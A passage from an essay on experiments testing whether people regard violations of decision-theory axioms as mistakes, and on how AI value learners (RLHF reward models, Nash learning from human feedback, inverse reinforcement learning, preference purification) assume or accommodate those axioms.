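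Whenever a subject's choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted, she saw the choices and the rule together. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part for the independence rule with 500 people online.

| Rule | Violations | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
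| Reverse of transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Reverse of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

Across all six axioms in the laboratory, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of violations and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes, though they decline to say this about violations in general.

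The case that people regard their own violations as mistakes is good for transitivity and poor for independence. In an online study, people who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and people who had accepted its reverse changed theirs to fit the reverse at exactly the same rate. Since hardly anyone could have a good reason to follow the reverse, people may have made many of these changes just to follow a rule.

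Another online result suggests the same thing. The subjects took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If people changed their choices because they had understood the point of the axiom, we might expect the more reflective ones to do so more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck rightly caution that this is only a correlation.

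### A reanalysis, axiom by axiom

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original analysis of revisions had pooled the six axioms, so axioms with more questions and people with more violations counted for more. It had also treated multiple choices by the same person as independent. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each rule a person had accepted, the share of violations that person corrected by changing their choices. They then compared each axiom with its reverse.

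The share was reliably higher for the axiom in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite its name, the second is a different axiom from independence. It requires that someone who picks an option from a set of three still pick it when one of the others is taken away. Sen's dinner guest violates it when he refuses the last apple.

Bayle and colleagues then tested this second axiom online on 451 new people, using a preregistered analysis plan. The axiom again did better than its reverse. People who had accepted and violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reverse.

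This confirms the direction of the earlier result but not its size. In the original laboratory data, the matching figures were about 71% and 17%. In the new sample, 78% of people accepted the axiom but 51% accepted its reverse, so accepting a rule cannot have meant much. Although the axiom did better than its reverse, people left most of their violations uncorrected.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people revise towards independence no more than towards its reverse. People may reject the axiom, or it may be so complicated that they do not recognise their violations. The first explanation fits the data badly. A subject who rejected independence could easily drop the rule, but in the laboratory subjects did so in only 16% of violations. Far more often, they left their choices in conflict with the rule.

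The data could not have revealed much rejection anyway, because only people who had already accepted an axiom got the chance to revise.

### Violations that people stand by

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, wanted to include people who reject an axiom from the start. In their experiment at the University of Bonn, every subject could reconsider each axiom and all related choices, whether or not she had accepted or violated it.

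They also dropped the reversed rules, because an absurd alternative may make an axiom look better than it would by itself. They renamed the axioms "choice assistants", which sounds less authoritative than "rules". And they displayed each pair of lotteries so that subjects could see what both would pay on the same random number, which makes possible regrets easy to notice.

The experiment covered transitivity and three other axioms. Stochastic dominance requires a person to choose one lottery over another if it gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some. Consistency requires her to treat lotteries with the same payoffs and probabilities alike, as Harsanyi's postulate of probabilistic equivalence does. Branch independence, which is close to the sure-thing principle, requires that if two lotteries share a payoff, replacing it in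 both with the same new payoff does not change her choice between them.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and changed her choices to fit it. They counted it as intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still violating it. The table covers the 237 subjects in the main experiment.

| Axiom | Accepted it at first | Violated it at least once | Intentional share of the clear cases |
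|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Across the four axioms, 70% of the clear violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. About 23% of the subjects had only intentional violations, 11% had only mistaken ones, and 11% never violated any axiom. More than half did not fit any of these groups.

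Some of the violations classed as intentional may not have been deliberate rejections of the axiom. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the subject declined the choice assistant at the beginning, declined it again at the end, and kept violating the axiom. She may have rejected the axiom, but she may also have wanted to make her own decisions or been too tired to reconsider them. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pointed out that someone who agrees with a rule and trusts herself to follow it has little reason to let it choose for her. The remaining 29% are stronger evidence of intentional violation, because these subjects first accepted the axiom, then saw what it would have chosen for them and turned it down.

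### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference between their results and the earlier ones. The first was that their format made regret visible by showing how the payoffs of two lotteries line up. To test this, they showed the same lotteries to another 112 subjects in the plainer format of the Ohio experiment, which leaves this information out. Nobody violated stochastic dominance in this format, because the better lottery was easy to spot. For each of the other three axioms, between 71% and 87% of violations were still intentional, so making regret visible does not explain why so many people stood by their violations.

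The second explanation was much better supported. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had declined an axiom at the start, as in the Ohio experiment, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, and to less than half for transitivity.

They did not run a version with reversed rules, and the wording and illustrations of the axioms also differed between the two experiments. It is therefore unclear how much those rules explain the higher acceptance of axioms in Ohio (85%, compared with 61% in Bonn).

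The two 2026 papers disagree most plainly about transitivity. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people regard their violations of it as mistakes, while Herweg and colleagues class nearly three quarters of the clear violations as intentional. Part of the disagreement comes from whom they count, but the lotteries were also different. One of the Bonn sets had the following payoffs:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
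|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who wants to avoid regret may choose Y over X, because X could leave her with €5 when she might have had €14. She may choose Z over Y, because Y could leave her with €3 when she might have had €9. But she may also choose X over Z, because Z could leave her with €9 when she might have had €24. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at lower stakes, 21 of 100 people made all three choices, which form a cycle.

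In two of the three transitivity tests from Ohio, by contrast, one option clearly had a higher average payoff and a lower risk of a bad result than the others. Bayle and colleagues think inattention probably caused the violations in those tests.

So people may well correct a cycle caused by carelessness but stand by one caused by regret. If the description of an outcome should include regret, some of the Bonn subjects did not violate transitivity. Both results rest on little data, however. There were 41 violations of transitivity in Ohio and 41 clear cases in Bonn, 30 of them intentional.

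### Whether people understand what they are violating

Bayle and colleagues offer complexity as their other explanation for independence. The three axioms that Nielsen and Rehbeck illustrated with mixtures of lotteries (independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance) were also the three that people revised towards least. Other research has found that people are worse at working out the value of a lottery when its prizes are themselves lotteries.

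In the independence questions, however, subjects chose between ordinary one-stage lotteries with the mixing already worked out. If complexity was a problem, they probably had trouble seeing how a rule about mixtures applied to choices that did not look like mixtures.

The Cornell experiment supports the complexity explanation, because violations fell by almost two thirds when people saw independence broken into simple pieces. The Osnabrück experiment counts against it. Subjects there read Savage's argument about the tickets, which involves no mixtures and concerned two choices they had just made. After reading it, 17 people who had made Allais's choices kept them, while 16 switched to respecting the sure-thing principle. Complexity probably explains only some violations of independence.

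The economist Ryan Oprea made a broader claim about complexity in 2024. He gave people tasks that resembled lotteries but involved no risk, so each had an objectively best answer. Their errors resembled people's usual departures from risk neutrality. He concluded that we can probably learn little about what is good for people from theories of risk preference designed to explain those departures. If he is right, much of the caution that Buchak defends may result only from difficulty with arithmetic.

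Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues examined this method in experiments with more than 4,000 people (*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, 2026). One pattern they studied was the common ratio effect, which violates independence. The cautious person showed this effect by preferring $50 for certain but taking the riskier gamble once each option came with a 50% chance of nothing.

Bernheim and colleagues found that some people mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. Someone who thinks a task involves risk will treat it as a gamble, so if her answers follow the same pattern as her risky choices, that does not show that those choices are errors. Among people who understood that there was no risk, the common ratio effect was much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones.

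They also excluded choices by people who had misunderstood the options, but this did not explain the effect as a mistake either. However, the check missed many plain errors in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was known, so it may have missed errors in the risky tasks too. Their results remove one reason for thinking that violations of independence are mistakes, but leave open whether they are.

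### Whether acceptance can settle what is rational

Much of the recent work responds to a 2010 proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa. In his view, a choice is irrational for the person who made it if she would want to change it after learning which axiom it violates and how, and rational if she would stand by it. The same choice might therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another. Gilboa thought economists could respond to violations by changing their theories, or could "go out and preach our classical theories", as Nielsen and Rehbeck quote him. His test is a way to decide between these responses.

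The test suits Savage's modest defence of the axioms. Savage could not refute the critic, but on Gilboa's view he would not need to. Maurice's friend could also apply the test by writing down his three preferences, pointing out the cycle, and asking whether he still holds them all.

A weakness of the test is that someone may stand by a choice because she has not understood the explanation. Gilboa describes a person who keeps the Allais preferences for this reason, and she is rational by his test. Benjamin and colleagues set a higher standard, which is what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors in reasoning. That seems closer to what we usually mean by rationality. But no experiment can create those conditions, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that they have assumed, not shown, that revised choices come closer to this ideal.

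Neither standard could establish that an axiom is binding. Even a unanimous survey would show only that its respondents accept the axiom, not that every rational agent must. Persistent violations would not show that an axiom isn't binding, either. Some people keep believing that a coin is due to land tails after five heads, however often someone explains the error, and this is no objection to probability theory. The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that philosophical argument alone should settle what is rational, because a standard that we adjust to fit people's behaviour cannot help us find errors in it.

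This goes too far, because some defences of the axioms, including Savage's and Harsanyi's, depend on how people react to them. These defences are weaker if as many people abandon the principle after hearing Allais's argument as adopt it after hearing Savage's. The same evidence hardly affects Broome's argument, which rests on the logic of comparatives.

Many people also give no clear answer when shown their violations. In the Ohio experiment, subjects left 37% of violations unchanged, still accepting the axiom and still choosing against it. Some may have been tired, since the share left unchanged rose from 31% the first time they could revise for a given axiom to 40% the last time. But Gilboa and two colleagues have argued that it is natural for a rule someone accepts to conflict with what she prefers in a particular case, and that she need not give up either for good. If so, her answer on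 one occasion may be weak evidence of what she would want on the next.

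## What a value learner loses when it assumes the axioms

A person who sees that her choices conflict with a rule she accepts can leave the conflict unresolved, as many subjects in the Ohio experiment did. Most value learners have no way to record such a conflict. Their designers build the axioms into the mathematics, so the learner treats people's choices as those of someone who satisfies the axioms but sometimes makes random errors.

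### How the axioms enter

A common way to train language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model then learns a score r for each response, usually by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(people choose A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 0.85 wins about 70% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high expected scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version.

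Scores are numbers, so any two responses can be compared and no three can form a cycle. Preferences based on scores are therefore complete and transitive. Training adds independence by averaging the scores of the responses the model might produce. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) traces it to the same formula.

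These assumptions do no harm if they are true. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that fitting the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true scores if people's choices follow it. The method still returns scores when the choices do not follow the model.

The person who could not compare the adventurous career with the secure job at either $40,000 or $41,000 might split her answers evenly in both cases if she had to choose. She might still choose the higher salary over the lower one 95% of the time. A reward model that gives each option a single score cannot match all three results. The best fit predicts that she chooses the $41,000 job over the $40,000 job 79% of the time, the $41,000 job over the adventurous career 66% of the time, and the adventurous career over the $40,000 job 66% of the time. The model therefore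 ranks the adventurous career between the two jobs, although she could not compare it with either.

The size of the gaps between scores is also questionable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gap between two outcomes by the gambles a person would accept, whereas the Bradley-Terry model measures it by how consistently people choose one over the other. Suppose 99% of people prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, but only 70% prefer it to an answer with slightly worse medical advice, because the difference is hard to judge. The Bradley-Terry gap is 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 0.85 for the worse advice. A system that maximises the expected score will then give the worse advice for certain to avoid a 20% risk of a spelling mistake, although nobody made a choice that supports this trade.

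### Goals that no reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, which an agent receives as it acts. Bowling and colleagues asked what must be assumed for this to be true. If the reward may depend on the whole history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are enough, because the designer can set the reward for each event to the change in utility it brings. The fifth axiom is needed only if the reward must depend on the latest event alone.

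Some ordinary goals violate even the first four axioms. Suppose a delivery company wants its robot to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10, and plan B earns 8 and uses 14. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works or stays idle, which earns nothing and uses 4. On average, plan A earns 2.5 and uses 7, while B earns 4 and uses 9. Both respect the limit, so the company prefers B. Mixing both plans with the same third option has reversed its preference, which violates independence, so no reward can express the company's goal exactly. Bowling and colleagues give an example with this structure.

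They also consider the objection that people often violate the axioms. They answer that people's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them, and that the theorem concerns only goals that someone can state rationally. This is a fair answer for a designer who writes down a goal in advance, but a value learner has to infer the goal from behaviour.

### Cycles in a reward model

Suppose people compare three responses, each pair equally often, and choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 70% of the time each. A reward model fits these choices best when it gives all three responses the same score, because raising any one score from there improves one prediction and worsens another by more. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference.

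If people compare some pairs more often than others, the reward model can get a preference backwards. Suppose it learns from 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and only 20 of C with A, with the same 70% majorities. The best fit now ranks A first and C last, and predicts that people choose A over C 72% of the time, when they actually choose C over A 70% of the time. A ranks first entirely because of the developers' decision about how often to show each pair.

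Such data can contain a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive. Suppose one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses this pattern, known as the Condorcet paradox, as a problem for combining the judgements of several evaluators. Although nobody in the group has violated an axiom, the reward model fails here because it treats the group as one person.

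*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and differences between annotators as separate ways the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. It traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, as in Temkin's example of the three cars.

But pooling cannot explain every cycle. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three claims that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A. So if everyone has a ranking and the same population judges all three pairs, the percentages agreeing with each claim can add up to at most 200. Three majorities of 70% add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the population must have cyclical preferences. Random slips do not weaken this conclusion, because they pull the total towards 150. If each majority is two thirds or less, we cannot tell from the percentages alone whether any individuals have cyclical preferences or only the group does.

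To find out, developers could ask the same people about all three pairs and record who gave each answer. The usual data set records only the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. But asking for rankings would hide any cycle in one person's preferences, as it did when the Cornell students typed in their rankings.

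### Learning preferences between pairs

One alternative is to learn the preference between each pair directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which allows cycles by giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In a simple version, responses A, B and C are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, and one response's lead over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120 degrees, so each lead is 0.87. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a 70% chance that the first response in each pair is preferred.

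A model like this can predict a cycle, but it does not determine which response to produce. In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues, and Gokul Swamy and colleagues, proposed choosing the response through a game, an approach now called Nash learning from human feedback. Two players each choose a lottery over responses, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer her response to her opponent's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing her lottery alone. No other lottery beats the equilibrium lottery more than half the time.

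When all three majorities are 70%, the equilibrium produces each response a third of the time. The difference from a reward model is clearer in a cycle with unequal majorities. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time.

| Response | Average win rate | Share in the equilibrium lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1/6 |
| B | 35% | 1/6 |
| C | 50% | 2/3 |

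A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks A first, and a system that maximises the reward always produces A, even though most people prefer C to A. The equilibrium favours C, because C beats A and loses only to B, which A beats heavily. Someone could still defend A because it wins most often on average. The pairwise model keeps information that the scores lose, but choosing by the game's equilibrium assumes that avoiding defeat by any single rival matters more than a good average.

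The equilibrium lottery also suits a group better than it suits one person. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which replaces the simultaneous game with a sequential one, notes that the equilibrium has to mix responses when no response has majority support. In a divided group, mixing at least gives each side something. But if Maurice's friend drew his holiday from such a lottery, he would prefer another holiday to whichever one came up. The game gives up transitivity, but because it uses the average probability of winning, it still weights each outcome by its probability. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* studies risk-sensitive games.

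This line of research has been active since 2024, when Gao, Chang and colleagues wrote in *REBEL* that they frequently saw intransitive preferences in practice. Much of the recent work is about computing the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard algorithm converges quickly to the equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate images, and *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) extends it to uncertain preferences.

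### A sure $58

A learner that assumes independence can go wrong even when it fits all its data perfectly. Suppose a woman values every dollar equally and follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². To her, a chance p of winning $x, and otherwise nothing, is worth p² × $x, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25.

If a person values a chance p of x dollars at p²x dollars, a value learner that assumes expected utility has to attribute her caution to how she values money. It infers that her utility for x dollars is √x. A chance p of x dollars then has an expected utility of p√x, the same as p²x dollars for certain. So the learner exactly predicts her value for every gamble between one prize and nothing.

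| Gamble | Her value | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $25 | $25 |
| 50% chance of $64, otherwise nothing | $16 | $16 |
| 80% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $64 | $64 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $36 | $52 | $64 |

The last gamble guarantees her $36 and adds an even chance of $64 more, so it is worth 36 + 0.25 × 64 = $52 to her. The learner gives it an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, the utility of $64. If the learner has to choose for her between the gamble and a sure $58, it will pick the gamble, but she would prefer the $58.

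The mistake comes from independence. She is indifferent between a certain $36 and a 60% chance of $100, since 0.6² × $100 = $36. Under independence, the learner can therefore replace the $36 in the last gamble with a 60% chance of $100. The gamble then becomes an 80% chance of $100, which is worth $64 to her. But the replacement removes the guarantee, which was worth $12 to her.

More choices between gambles with one prize will not correct the error. Her choices among these gambles do not violate independence, so further examples only make the learner more confident. It needs data on gambles in which she wins something whatever happens. Offering her the last gamble against sure amounts between $52 and $64 would reveal the error, because she would take the sure amount every time and the learner would predict that she takes the gamble.

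Another test is to add a fixed sum to both outcomes of a gamble. Adding $36 to each outcome of the second gamble in the table produces the last gamble, which she values at exactly $36 more. The learner predicts an increase of $48.

The learner could not repair the error by changing its assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to her. If its utility function were another power of x, only a power of about −1.15 would match her $52. With that power, having nothing is infinitely bad, so she would have to refuse any gamble with a chance of winning nothing, however small, but the first three rows of the table show that she does not.

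How much the error matters depends on how often the learner chooses for her. If it makes four independent choices of this kind, she values taking all four gambles at $237 and taking the sure money all four times at $232, so she would want it to gamble every time, for the same reason Jacob accepted a package of bets. Even a learner with her correct risk function would therefore have to work out which of her choices to evaluate together.

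### Learners that model attitudes to risk

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of error in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot chooses among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and 50 simulated runs of each action show what might follow. Artificial users compare the actions, some by maximising expected utility and others by following cumulative prospect theory. In this version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank, as in Buchak's rule, and losses count for more than gains.

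One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the user's attitude to risk along with her values. For users who followed prospect theory, the second learner chose substantially better actions by the users' own standards, and it improved as it saw more comparisons. For users who maximised expected utility, and so didn't violate the axioms, the first learner did better because the second had extra parameters that made it slower to learn. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real people.

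Their learner would also misread the woman who wants the $58. Its weighting curve leaves a chance of about 37% unchanged, so it can't give a 50% chance a weight below about 0.37, but she gives it 0.25. The learner would have to attribute the rest of her caution to how she values money, which is a smaller version of the mistake it was designed to avoid.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from sequences of actions, and most of its models assume that people care only about the expected total reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people's willingness to take a risk often depends on what they already have. Someone with €1,000 in her wallet may give up a sure €50 for a chance of €150, while someone with an empty wallet may not. Lazzati and Metelli therefore add a utility function for the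 total reward, separate from the reward function. Their method assumes the learner already knows the reward function and must find only the utility function.

Even then, several utility functions usually fit the same behaviour, and some of them lead to wrong predictions in a new setting. Observing the person in several settings reduces this problem. But the model still maximises expected utility, so it allows for ordinary caution but not for violations of independence. It would fit a square-root utility function to the woman's one-prize gambles and choose the wrong option when she was offered $58.

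### Learners that allow for mistakes

The learners described so far take people's choices as a guide to what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes one that can conclude that someone chose badly. It allows for false beliefs and for a kind of impatience that makes a person take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

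In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, someone walks through a neighbourhood three times to find a place to eat. She ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that assumes consistent choices infers that she prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to chance. Their learner also allows for the possibility that she may set out for the café and give in to temptation when she passes the doughnut shop. It assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café.

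They also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, and the explanations that involved temptation got the highest ratings. This shows that the learner's inferences about such cases are much like people's. The walker was imaginary, so the result does not show that the learner or the participants are right about real people.

This approach keeps the axioms as a description of what people want and attributes every violation to beliefs or planning. It suits cases like the doughnuts, where most of us recognise the temptation. To apply it to Maurice, the designer would have to decide in advance which of his fear of mountains, his boredom with Rome or his dislike of cowardice is the bias.

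Other simulations confirm that a wrong assumption about how people choose can ruin the inference. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) had a learner watch someone who was still getting to know her environment. When the learner assumed that her habits were already settled, it gave the right reward only slightly more probability than a random guess among the 25 candidates would.

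Progress since then has been modest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both the economic and the machine-learning literature and finds relatively little work on people who are not fully rational. It also describes how well the usual assumption of rationality can work. Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on them improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers choose routes often and soon find out how long they take, so their choices are probably close to what they want. People choose a career or a medical treatment much less often, so those choices may be a less reliable guide to what they want.

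### Separating values from errors

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not determine what they want. Rawat and Rust point out, for example, that a learner can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that when people do not choose as the learner assumes, the method still finds a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs.

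Some of this ambiguity is easy to remove. A self-driving car might learn a reward from city traffic that predicts city driving well but fails on country roads, because the reward combines what drivers want with how city traffic behaves. Observing the same drivers in two sufficiently different environments can separate the two, if the drivers choose nearly optimally in both environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is much worse without that condition. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns it into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, including, at the extreme, one that produces the same behaviour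 whatever she wants.

So a learner could conclude that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, that she wants nothing, or that she wants the opposite and always picks the worst available action. All three fit everything she does, and they would fit equally well in every other environment. Whatever the learner then does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

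When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The three absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart, with both the planner and the reward function reversed, that is almost exactly as simple.

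The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, which nobody has been able to define precisely. The further claim that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a sensible explanation has to include many details about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image shows that a learner cannot work out what someone wants by favoring simple explanations.

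No designer would take the mirror image seriously. The woman who wants the $58 has more plausible rivals:

| Explanation of her choices | What serves her better |
|---|---|
| She values every dollar equally and cares about guarantees | $58 |
| She values every dollar equally, and her caution is a mistake | The gamble, with an expected payoff of $68 |
| Extra dollars are worth less to her, and she undervalues gambles with a guaranteed prize by mistake | The gamble, worth $64 |

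Each explanation can predict all her choices, including the ones the expected-utility learner got wrong. Those choices show that she does not follow expected utility, but they do not show whether she would be better off if she did.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or which kinds of reasoning count as rational. Some of these assumptions are modest, and few people would dispute them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed only that a server wants to win the game. Given that assumption and some restrictions on how the serve affects the score, the servers' choices revealed mistaken beliefs about where to aim. For the woman, however, a designer would have to assume an answer to a question on which Buchak and her critics disagree, whether it is reasonable to give up some expected benefit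 for a guarantee.

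## Whether a value learner should correct violations or preserve them

Health economists had to decide what to do about violations long before AI developers did. To compare treatments, a health service needs to know how bad it is to live with a given condition. One way to find out is to ask patients what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

Suppose a woman with chronic back pain would accept a 10% risk of death, but no more, for a treatment that would otherwise restore her to full health. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility theory gives life with back pain a utility of 0.9, because she finds it as good as a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death.

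### Correcting patients' answers

People tend to give losses more weight than gains, and the patient may see death as losing the life she has. In 2001 the economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to remove such effects. They accepted expected utility as the standard for medical decisions but not as a description of how people answer questions about risk. Their method therefore uses prospect theory to infer the patient's utilities from her answer, then calculates expected utility with those utilities.

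Let u be the utility of life with back pain. The cure would gain her 1 − u, and death would cost her u. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. If she is indifferent at a 10% risk, then

0.9 × (1 − u) = 0.1 × 2.25 × u,

which gives u = 0.8. If we also use their 1992 estimates of how people weight probabilities, u falls to about 0.65. A year without back pain then adds 0.35 to her utility instead of 0.1. A health service that pays £20,000 for a year of full health would pay £7,000 for that year instead of £2,000.

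Economists call this approach preference purification. It treats departures from standard theory as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly.

There is a good practical case for correcting violations. Different ways of asking about the same condition produce different utilities, and a health service has to settle on one. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and his colleagues, the correction removed the gap between two common methods. A value learner also has to act on conflicting answers, and many people want their choices to be consistent, or at least transitive. A single ranking lets an adviser compare options the person has never considered together.

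But closing the gap between two methods shows only that the formula describes how people's answers depend on the question. The formula could do that equally well if giving extra weight to losses were reasonable rather than a mistake. The patient may refuse a higher risk because she has young children, and the correction would still treat part of her refusal as an error, using a figure estimated from other people's choices about money.

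### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that purification relies on an implausible picture of people, in which each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists who use this picture describe the shell's psychology but simply assume that the agent inside is rational.

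In a familiar example, a diner takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He may not be making an error of reasoning, since he knows what both taste like and seeing the cake first makes him want it. Even with perfect attention and logic, his preference might depend on how the food is arranged. He may therefore have no true preference between them, but a learner designed to infer one will still output one.

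*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent who already has the purified preferences. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be what a person's attitudes would have to be to fit together.

This account is more plausible, but it doesn't tell a learner which preference to change. The diner would be consistent whether he always took cake or always took fruit.

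Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, explains that orthodox welfare economics tries to avoid paternalism by inferring people's interests from their choices. If those choices don't fit a single set of preferences, economists need some other way to avoid imposing their own views. A purifier who chooses cake for the diner is still imposing a view about what the diner should have.

### Preferences with gaps

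Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject expected utility as a norm for both people and AI systems. In one of their examples, a person can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have thought hard and still have no preference. A system that gives each option a single score will nearly always rank one higher, and may then steer her towards it before she has made up her mind.

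They suggest several alternatives to a single score, including utilities that are ranges. For the person who could not compare an adventurous career with a secure job, a learner might give the secure job a utility of 50 at $40,000 and 51 at $41,000, and the adventurous career a range from 40 to 60. If it ranks one option above another only when the first option's whole range is higher, it will rank the secure job at the higher salary above the same job at the lower one and leave the adventurous career unranked against both. This fits her preferences but gives her no advice about which career to choose.

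Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that a learner treat many apparent errors as the result of limited time and attention. They want it to give more weight to choices people make after longer thought, rather than preserve everything people do.

Their case is strongest against completeness. They rely partly on Thornley's reply to the money pump for incomplete preferences, and partly on the difficulty of computing what would maximise expected utility. Neither argument gives much support to Maurice's cycle or a preference for guarantees. They are right that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, but neither do most weaker theories.

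### Acting on someone else's attitude to risk

An AI system that makes bookings or investments for someone needs some attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to choose it. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude. The developer sets the attitude of an off-the-shelf tool, and users choose among tools as savers choose among investment funds.

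Clatterbuck and colleagues ask us to imagine a cautious client whose adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and wins. If she cares about risk only because it affects how much money she ends up with, she seems to have lost nothing. If she minds the risk itself, she has lost something despite the profit. They think the first view fits tools better and the second fits proxies.

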